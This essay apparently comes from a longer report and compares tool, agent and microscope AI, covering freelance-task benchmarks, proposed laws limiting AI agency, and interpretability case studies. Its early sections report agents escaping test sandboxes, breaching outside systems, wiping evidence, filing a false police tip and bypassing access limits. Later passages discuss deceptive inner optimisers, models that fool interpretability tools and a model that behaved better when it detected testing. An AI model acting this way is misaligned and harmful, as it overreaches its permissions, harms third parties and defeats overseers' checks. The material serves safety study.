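Karnofsky recommended tool AI in 2012, and he also thought that it "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work. This looked like a good forecast for about ten years. In 2023, when commenters discussed it in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, the best-known general AI systems were chatbots, which answered questions and left it to the user to act on the answers. One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing this, but thought that Branwen was ultimately being proved right, because developers were turning the models into agents as fast as they could to make money.

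Another commenter pointed out that the danger also differed from what theorists had described. They had worried that an AI told to fill a cauldron would flood the room to make sure it succeeded, but a robot running a language model would probably just fill the cauldron and stop when asked. A third replied that none of this would matter if someone trained "a hyperdesperate superplanning simplewanter", meaning a ruthless maximizer with a simple goal.

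The best evidence on how useful agents have become is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's instructions, the necessary files and the finished work of a human professional, who took 29 hours on average. An agent gets the instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Trained evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

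In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about 6 of the 230 that the researchers keep private for testing. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 95 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

This is a large change in thirteen months, and it is hard to see how a tool in Karnofsky's sense could match it. A chatbot can explain how to make an animated product video, but the client would still need the skills and most of the 29 hours. However, the index doesn't compare agents with skilled people who use AI tools, which would be the fairest test of whether developers could do without agents. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require talking to the client, where a human probably adds most.

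Karnofsky was right that developers could separate calculating from executing, since the same model can run as a chatbot or as an agent, but he wrongly expected them to usually leave out the execution.

### Answers that anyone can check

The freelance projects suggest a compromise in which the agent works freely in its own workspace and a person decides whether to use the result. This is most attractive when the result is easy to check, as with a formal mathematical proof.

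Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first proof, which Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, is long and very difficult. Formalising it means rewriting it in a language so precise that a simple program can verify every step. A mathematician then only has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the theorem. This removes Yudkowsky's worry that people can't check a plan they don't understand, but only for questions with a formal answer.

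A machine-checked proof is an ideal product for a tool AI, but the models did not work like tools when they produced it. Nobody could have approved every step of a project that long at that speed. The checker also examines only the proof, so it would accept a correct one even if the system had broken into another company's computers to get more processing power.

A developer can reduce this risk by confining the system. A system that writes proofs is much easier to confine than an agent that books flights, because it needs only a computer, the checker and a mathematical library. But confinement can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026).

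### What agents have done on real websites

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached it from inside a test environment, or about one for every 47,000 runs. This rate comes from cybersecurity exercises and is a poor guide to ordinary use.

In its September assessment of these incidents, Anthropic found that the models had kept trying throughout to solve the exercises they had been given, and that in some cases they had tried to end the task. They hadn't hidden evidence or worked with other agents. But when researchers edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has instructed the model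 to conduct a cyberattack.

According to Fortune (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence.

A sceptic quoted in the same article objects to the phrase "going rogue", because in the Anthropic case the agents were only doing what people had told them to do. A commentator who spoke to Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press similarly said that anyone who gives an AI a goal and lets it choose the means should expect some means that nobody intended. Both remarks seem fair, and they make the incidents poor evidence that current models pursue power for its own sake. But they are not very reassuring, because agents are useful for their ability to find their own way to a result, and the same ability got them into other organisations'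 computers.

Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, some of it on US government websites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. The table includes a rough guess about whether tool mode, in which a person approves every step, would have prevented each kind.

| What Claude did | Would a person approving each step have stopped it? |
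|---|---|
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have | Very likely |
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Probably, if the reviewer understood the command |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | Perhaps, but it might look like an ordinary download |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages | Perhaps not, since a short link looks harmless |

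One of the forms was a false tip about a killing, which Claude sent to Philadelphia police. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents. Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

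Anthropic made its own agents somewhat more like tools by cutting off their internet access. This restriction is relatively easy to accept in internal tests, where researchers can substitute a simulated website for a real one. But paying customers who want an agent to compare suppliers or file a form need it to have internet access.

### Keeping AI to tools by law

If competition pushes developers towards agents, a developer who prefers tools may need rules that bind everyone. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes such rules in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to stop companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, the combination that concerns him most. Companies could still build systems that lack at least one of the three. His idea of a tool is therefore broader than Karnofsky's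 and includes, for example, a self-driving car, which acts without approval but is not general.

Aguirre would limit the computation used for any one system to 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. He would also make companies strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and give lighter treatment to developers who avoid the combination. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, a 2025 paper that measures agency by independence, persistence and rigidity of preferences, suggests regulating agency more directly, through limits for particular fields and insurance that costs more for systems with more agency.

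Computation is relatively easy to regulate because advanced chips are expensive and only a few companies can make them. But it is an indirect measure of what Aguirre wants to prevent. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, after three years a developer could build, within the same limit, a system that would once have needed eight times as much computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect harmless systems too. A limit on computation would also apply equally to a chatbot and an agent that runs on the same model.

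Rules about agency address the right problem but are harder to enforce. A customer may be able to turn a tool into an agent with a short program on their own computer. A company that runs its model on its own servers could look for signs of this, such as thousands of rapid requests that each contain the result of the last. But it would have trouble telling a forbidden agent from a permitted one, because the law would have to specify the bright line that Drexler says is missing. Liability avoids part of this difficulty, since a court can examine a particular system after it has caused harm. It is little help, though, if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

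How much such rules would hurt a country depends on whether Drexler or Branwen is right about services. If Drexler is right, a country could forbid open-ended general agents and still have AI do most of its work through many limited systems. If Branwen is right, the country would fall further behind countries without the rule every year. For now, the freelance results give some support to Branwen's view, because a general model achieved them, but nobody has put comparable money into a collection of narrow services. An international agreement would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but only if each government could verify that the others were complying. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres, but they would have little chance of finding someone running a downloaded, capable model in a loop at home.

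## What is a microscope AI, and what would make it safe?

A microscope AI is a trained model that people use by studying its internal workings. They train it to predict data, work out what it has learned, and then act on that knowledge without relying on the model's answers. Yudkowsky worried that a tool AI would have to choose its explanations for their effect on the user. A microscope AI gives no explanations, so its users have to produce their own.

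Chris Olah, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed microscope AI. Evan Hubinger described the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah. Nick Cammarata coined the term, and the idea owes a lot to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who had written about using AI to extend human thought.

### Studying the translator instead of the translation

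Olah explains the idea with Google Translate. Someone who types in a sentence and reads the translation is using it as a tool. The network must have learned a great deal about both languages to translate well, but the user sees almost none of what it learned. A microscope would be an interface to all of that knowledge.

For example, English has one common word for "you", while French has the familiar *tu* and the polite *vous*. A network that translates from English has to select one based on the rest of the text. Used as a tool, it simply outputs a word, such as *vous*. Used as a microscope, it could let a linguist with good interpretability tools find out which English phrases led to *vous*, and the linguist might learn something about politeness that no grammar book mentions.

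Olah had earlier compared this to a telescope. Studying how a telescope magnifies the sky teaches people about the telescope, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable. He thinks understanding a model has to imply understanding its data. But the data may not represent the world well. If most of the translator's French came from parliamentary debates, it may have learned that questions about fishing quotas call for *vous*, so the linguist would still have to check her discovery with French speakers.

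Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turns the idea into a procedure with two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data of interest, and use interpretability tools to verify that it is only predicting and not optimising for anything.
2. Use the same tools to find out what it has learned, and let people make their decisions with that knowledge.

The 2019 account also allows "some automated way" of acting on the insights. Automating this step would remove much of the benefit, because a program that reads a model's knowledge and acts on it is an agent, even if the model is harmless by itself.

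### How people read out what a model has learned

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, and each number is the activity of one neuron. In early image-recognition models, researchers could sometimes tell what a single neuron responded to. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), describes a car detector that responded to signals from wheel detectors lower in the picture. When Amodei, Olah and others at Anthropic studied language models, they found that most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas.

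The simplest way to look for a concept in this jumble is a probe, a small program that tries to predict some property of the input from the network's activity. To look for politeness in the translator, the linguist could:

1. collect 2,000 English sentences that human translators have marked as *tu* or *vous*;
2. run the network on them and record the activity of one layer;
3. use half the sentences to find a weighted sum of the activity that separates the two kinds;
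4. test that sum on the other half.

If the probe is right 95% of the time, the layer contains information about politeness. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes detect only correlations. If polite sentences tend to be longer, the probe may be measuring length, and even if it measures politeness, the network may not use that information. A probe also finds only concepts that someone thought to look for, so it is much better at checking for a known danger than at discovering new knowledge.

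Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody has listed in advance. They deal with superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. Here is an invented case with three concepts and two neurons:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 1 | 0 |
| Weather | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Food | −0.5 | −0.87 |

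The first neuron reacts to all three concepts, so it looks meaningless by itself. Someone who knew the patterns could easily tell that activity of (−0.5, 0.87) means weather. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns such patterns from many examples of activity. It tries to rebuild each example from as few patterns as possible, by minimising

‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

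Here h is the activity, each d is a pattern, or "feature", and each f is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example, strengths of 0, 1 and 0 reconstruct the weather activity exactly. So do strengths of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, because the three patterns add up to zero. The penalty favours the first set of strengths, which is the one a person can understand.

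Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One stood for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and another for genres of music that express discontent. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to label them all, so researchers had another AI system suggest the labels. But this means that a microscope's users depend on an AI's answers after all.

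Researchers check what a feature does by changing it and watching the effect. When Anthropic amplified a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. The linguist could do the same with the politeness feature. If *tu* became *vous* and nothing else changed, she would have good evidence that the network uses the feature to choose between them.

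The same kind of test can trace several steps of a calculation. Amodei explains that when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers call such a group of connected features a circuit. If this account is right, replacing "Texas" with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento".

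These methods can still mislead. Sharkey and colleagues discuss interpretability illusions, in which a convincing explanation turns out to be wrong. A feature that seems to represent politeness in a thousand sentences might represent business letters instead, and the linguist would discover this only when she tried other kinds of text.

Researchers are also still improving the basic interpretability methods. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is used to read the concepts in a model's middle layers. It averages, over many positions in a text, how small changes in a layer's activity affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add mostly noise. Their version sorts the activity into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's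 reasoning, though they present this as an early result.

### Why the model would have no reason to mislead its readers

Training adjusts a predictive model to improve its predictions of fixed data. People build the interpretability tools separately and use them after training. If some pattern inside the model misled a researcher, training would not have favoured it for that effect, because the researcher's reaction never affected the score. This is consequence invariance again, with the further advantage that people don't have to rely on the model's answers.

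*Transparency and AGI safety* illustrates the point with AlphaGo. A Go program could in principle encode a dangerous DNA sequence in its moves so that somebody might build it. AlphaGo doesn't do this, because nothing in its training selected for it. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a predictor's internal activity, which training rewards only for contributing to an accurate prediction.

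A microscope also avoids some of the problems with oracles. A forecast can start a bank run only if someone publishes it, and people can study how a model predicts bank runs without publishing a forecast. A model that predicts text may also have learned how a hostile AI would write. An oracle's user could receive such an AI's most persuasive document, while a microscope's user would at worst find a representation of a persuasive writer, which is much less likely to persuade her.

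This protection depends on keeping interpretability tools out of training. Olah is also interested in using them to reward models for reasoning in the right way, but he and his co-authors warned that this could teach a model to fool the interface. What people saw inside the model would then partly reflect what they had rewarded.

Discarding models that fail an inspection creates a milder version of the same pressure. Suppose 1 in 10 trained models contains a dangerous process and the inspection catches 9 in 10 of these. Only about 1 in 91 of the models that pass would then be dangerous. But if developers kept changing their training method until its models passed, they might arrive at one that hides dangerous processes instead of preventing them.

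### Could the predictor contain an optimiser?

The safety argument assumes that the model is only a predictor. It could instead contain an inner optimiser, a process with its own goal, and misleading people could serve that goal even though training never rewarded deception. In a 2020 assessment, Hubinger finds that microscope AI has one clear advantage over agents. An agent's developers have to judge whether its internal goals are good, while a microscope's developers can stop if they find any optimisation. The microscope developers' rule is much easier to apply, provided they can recognise optimisation.

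Prediction may be inseparable from optimisation. A model that predicts a strong chess player's next move has to work out which moves are good, which probably requires some kind of search. The same applies to predicting what a company will charge or how a general will respond to an attack. Hubinger thinks that any model able to answer "what is the best action for agent A to take?" must implicitly run an optimisation algorithm. If so, developers would have to exclude such questions, find a way to estimate the answers without optimising, or show that this kind of search is safe. Excluding the questions would limit what people could learn from the model, because much of what they want to understand involves other people's choices.

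Inspection would have to distinguish harmless search, such as looking for the best chess move only to predict it, from dangerous search, which serves some goal of the model's own. Hubinger also worries that a model could start to optimise, and perhaps to deceive, before the tools can detect it, in which case later inspections may come too late.

A more theoretical doubt comes from Paul Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisers. Such a predictor would consider every program that fits the data, giving more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs would simulate whole worlds, and the inhabitants of those worlds might realise that someone was using their output as a prediction. They could predict accurately for a long time and then lie when it suited them. Hubinger concludes that a microscope AI would probably not be safe in the limit of perfect prediction.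 But no real computer can run that procedure, and he leaves open whether practical approximations have the same problem. The argument seems to be weak evidence about practical systems, such as a network trained on medical records.

If an inner optimiser did form, it would have far less opportunity to influence people in a microscope than in an oracle, where it could put anything into its answers. It could influence people only through their study of its activity, which they might carry out with tools that did not exist when training ended. A very capable system might still manage this, especially if another AI system labels the features. A greater practical risk is that somebody will run the model and read its answers. A microscope is an ordinary trained model, so anyone who has a copy can use it as an oracle or put it in a loop to make it an agent.

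### Dangerous knowledge and missing knowledge

People could also learn dangerous information from a microscope AI. A model that has learned why some proteins cause disease may also contain the information needed to design a more harmful protein. Scientist AI has a guardrail that can block risky answers, but a microscope AI has no equivalent, because its users read the knowledge directly from the network. Its owners could control who examines it or leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, but either would limit what people could learn.

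Hubinger has a related worry about STEM AI, a similar proposal to train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics. The technology it produces could make powerful AI much easier to build without making it any easier to control. This worry applies less to microscope AI, which can also help people understand AI systems. But that understanding has its own risks, and Olah agrees that interpretability probably speeds up AI development. He argues that if understanding models helps people design better ones than automated trial and error can, progress will be faster, but designers will also know much more about what they are building. If it doesn't help, he expects neither effect. Overall, he expects the benefit to be larger than the harm.

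Missing knowledge may be a more common problem. Suppose a model's prediction of whether a drug damages the liver depends on ten features, and the tools have a 90% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the tools have only about a 35% chance of finding all ten. If they miss one, a chemist who studies the other nine may believe she understands the prediction.

Her picture is incomplete, but the model isn't hiding the tenth feature, so the picture isn't slanted against her. However, if she searches thousands of molecules for those that look safest on the nine features she knows, she may choose some that damage the liver through the tenth, much as the health ministry's tool picked out dangerous treatments. She should therefore treat the microscope's findings as hypotheses and test them before anyone takes the drug.

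### From clearer concepts to alien ones

A microscope AI would be most valuable if it modeled its training data better than people do. Olah guesses that how easy a model is to interpret depends on how capable it is. Very simple models are easy to interpret; a linear regression is a short list of weights. Somewhat larger models are confusing, he thinks, because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve, their concepts become clearer. He found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one.

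He expects this trend to continue until models reach about human level. After that, their concepts would still be precise, but increasingly alien to people. Hubinger suspects that models would become harder to interpret at that point because humans would be interpreting them without help, and that people with AI assistance could keep interpreting them for longer.

If Olah is right, a microscope would work best on models that know roughly what people already know. It could still be useful, since a model of average human ability that has read every medical record could notice patterns that no doctor has had the chance to see. But a microscope would be a poor way to extract knowledge from a superintelligence.

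Olah also doubts that microscopes can compete with agents, and mostly agrees with Gwern Branwen about this. When he listed four ways interpretability could make AI safer, he put microscopes last, behind inspecting models for faults, designing them deliberately and giving them feedback on how they reason. But he objected that people worried about a race to build dangerous AI had simply accepted that somebody must build agents. He thought microscopes might become practical if machine-learning researchers came to value understanding more, or if the leading group of developers was far enough ahead to take its time.

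Hubinger is slightly more hopeful in *An overview of 11 proposals*. He thinks developers can probably train powerful predictors competitively, but he is much less sure how much it would cost to extract what the predictors have learned. A microscope can't control a robot's fingers or make thousands of small decisions that are each worth too little to justify hiring a person. It might be enough for a few important decisions, such as those made by a chief executive or the head of a research programme, where the person's time is a minor expense. It might also teach people how to build other systems safely.

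### How far has interpretability come?

In 2019 Olah imagined turning a neural network back into code that people could read. The code might be as long as that of the Linux operating system, which runs to tens of millions of lines, but it would describe the network faithfully. Few researchers now expect this to happen soon.

The gaps are easiest to see in sparse autoencoders. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most about 3% of the total. Sharkey and colleagues report a test on GPT-4 that used an autoencoder with 16 million features. When researchers replaced GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features capture much of what GPT-4 does, but they miss a good part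 of what made it better than its predecessors, which is probably what users of a microscope AI would most want to study.

Amodei was still optimistic in 2025, betting that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had largely given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. It found that most methods struggled with the large models and long chains of reasoning that now matter most, and near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach.

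The team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It predicted that probes built from the autoencoders' features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes" because this boring technique works. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

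Partial understanding of a network can still be very useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour and found none, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. Without needing to understand the rest of the network, researchers then subtracted the pattern of activity that represented this awareness, and the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

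An OpenAI researcher defended the original goal the same month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour of a language model took more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words, each with 64 channels. By 2025, OpenAI's researchers could explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though they did this in small models trained from scratch to be easy to read. The same researcher admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. A reply to the article argues that humans cannot fully understand these models, because the models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold.

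In 2026 Cammarata, now at the start-up Goodfire, revived the debate with a 26,000-word essay arguing that networks are much easier to read than researchers had thought. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives his example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cars and cats. He now says the neuron detects a V shape that cars and cats share, whereas researchers had taken such neurons as evidence that networks were hopelessly complex. Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Cammarata and his colleagues plan to publish results on modern language models, which would be much better evidence than one neuron in an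 old image model.

The companies with the most advanced models are using interpretability mainly to find misbehaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved over the past year from trying to understand models completely to safety work that should produce benefits within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what it does write reveals less about how it reached an answer.

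These limits matter more for a microscope's safety than for its usefulness. Researchers can learn something valuable from a few features and confirm it by experiment, as they have begun to do in chess, genomics and Alzheimer's research. But Hubinger's first step requires them to verify that nothing in the network is optimising, and they can't do that while most of the network is unexplained.

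## What have people learned so far by looking inside trained models?

People should learn something true and new from a microscope AI, and be able to use that knowledge without consulting the model again. So far researchers have come closest in chess and medicine. In genomics they have mostly found things that biologists already knew. These rediscoveries are a good test of interpretability tools, because people can check the answers, but they add little to our knowledge of genomes.

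DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its internal activity. Researchers later searched the same program for ideas that human players didn't have.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts behind whole plans, not single moves. Their method went roughly like this:

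1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separated the versions was something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they recorded the network's activity along the line of play AlphaZero chose and along worse lines that it had considered.
3. They searched for a weighted sum of the activity, using as few neurons as possible, that was consistently higher along the chosen line (or consistently lower, if the plan was to avoid something). They treated each such sum as a candidate concept.
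4. They discarded candidates that were useless or already familiar to humans.

To test whether a concept was useful, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, and trained it on some examples. The concept passed if this training improved play on new examples more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, the researchers checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games could, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

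Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
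| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their scores rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the results imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still probably be real, but its size would be much less certain.

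It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have picked up the specific concepts, or they may have realised that the answers would be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would help to settle the question. The study included such a control for the early version of AlphaZero but not for the grandmasters, and few players at their level are available to form one. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

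In one puzzle, for example, the natural move for White is to put a bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreats it to that square. The pawn move looks harmless but exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and described one of the moves as useful but "not natural".

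This concept has no name, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what its examples have in common. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, which are its outputs, and the researchers used its internals only to decide which moves to show them. The method is therefore half microscope AI and half tool AI. That doesn't matter in chess, but teaching from the outputs of a system that might have reasons to mislead people would give up much of the protection that microscope AI is supposed to provide.

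### From an Alzheimer's model to a simple classifier

The best example of microscope AI so far comes from a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data, including data on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The company then used the model to detect Alzheimer's from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. It worked well, but nobody knew which signals the model relied on.

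Prima Mente brought in Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and services. Goodfire published the results in January 2026 in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Probes showed that Pleiades accurately represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment. A sparse autoencoder then helped show which of these mattered for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

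The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, but Goodfire reports that nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's.

This work counts as microscope AI because the researchers then put Pleiades aside and built a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted measurements. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They trained the formula on 81 people from one Oxford study and tested it on 25 people from another. For comparison, they built similar formulas from signals that other researchers had proposed.

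The table gives each formula's AUROC, which is the chance that the formula scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect formula gives 1.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
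| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the single signals, but the intervals overlap so much that the order of the signals could change with more people. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, for example, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by a twelfth, or about 0.08.

The final classifier did no better than guessing (0.51) on people with Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it detects Alzheimer's specifically and not brain disease in general.

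Even a larger study with the same result would not explain why fragment length works. Goodfire says interpretability can identify what a model relies on, but not whether that reflects the disease or an accident of how people collected the data. For example, if clinics stored patients' blood longer than other people's and storage changed the fragments, a model could learn to detect storage time. Testing on a second group of people makes such an accident less likely but doesn't rule it out, so somebody still has to find a biological mechanism.

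Some of this work is under way. In *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, an advertisement for its services, Goodfire promises a publication on the experimental validation. The trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is running long-term studies with blood samples and brain tissue. But the publications listed on Goodfire's *Research* page, which ran to June 2026, included no follow-up, and no outside laboratory seems to have published a check of the finding.

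Doctors don't need to wait for it, either. CLP's *Blood Test Brings Alzheimer's Diagnostic Accuracy in Primary Care to Specialist Levels* covers a 1,300-patient study from 2026 in which an existing blood test helped family doctors diagnose Alzheimer's with up to 93% accuracy. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.78, which is an AUROC. Even so, fragment length is interesting mainly as a clue about the disease and as a possible addition to other tests.

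### Known biology in a genome model

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model from the Arc Institute trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of living things. Evo 2 received only the sequences, with no explanation of what they do, so it must have learned any biological concepts it contains from patterns in the letters.

It does contain many of them. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, published in February 2025, describes features that respond to:

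- stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and the boundaries where coding parts of a gene meet non-coding parts;
- common shapes that the resulting proteins fold into, such as spirals and sheets;
- RNA molecules that help to build proteins;
- prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's DNA.

The protein shapes are the most impressive, since DNA affects them only indirectly. But all of these are rediscoveries, which was almost inevitable given the method. Goodfire validated features by measuring how well they matched concepts biologists had already marked on genomes, so a feature for something unknown to biology would have matched nothing.

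Two outside groups have since examined Evo 2 in this way, and both found that the features were real but less useful than simpler methods. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature responded cleanly to the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activity and about 0.79 for the best conventional program.

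In *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, the second group (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) trained its own sparse autoencoder on Evo 2. They wanted to separate real large changes in human DNA from sequencing errors. Without any labels, the autoencoder produced a feature for deletions of Alu elements, which are short sequences repeated many times in human DNA. Almost 99% of the deletions that activated the feature overlapped a known Alu element. Another feature responded almost only to the X chromosome, and a third responded only to errors.

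But the autoencoder failed as a filter. Its features scored 91% to 92% on a measure that combines missed variants and false alarms. Accepting every candidate would have scored 93.8%, and a standard method with 15 hand-picked measurements scored 95.7%. Kalra and colleagues suggest using such features to generate hypotheses, which people could then build into simpler models. The Alzheimer's researchers did this with fragment length.

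The prophage study may have found some new prophages. The genome models flagged 305 regions that were missing from the published list. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed all of them by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages. However, they found these by running classifiers over the genomes and reading the output, so the result came from using the models as tools.

### Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants

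A family whose child has a rare condition may get a genetic test and learn only that the child has a "variant of uncertain significance". ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants, contains about two million of these. In April 2026 Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic released predictions for all 4.2 million variants in the database, based on Evo 2's internal activity. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes how they made them:

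1. Run Evo 2 on the normal sequence and on the sequence with the variant, and record how its activity differs.
2. Use one probe to estimate from this difference whether the variant causes disease.
3. Use other probes to estimate which known biological functions the variant disrupts, such as the places where a cell cuts and rejoins RNA.
4. Give these results to a language model, which writes an explanation.

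A laboratory can test the explanation. For example, if it suggests that a variant interferes with cutting RNA, the laboratory can examine the child's RNA.

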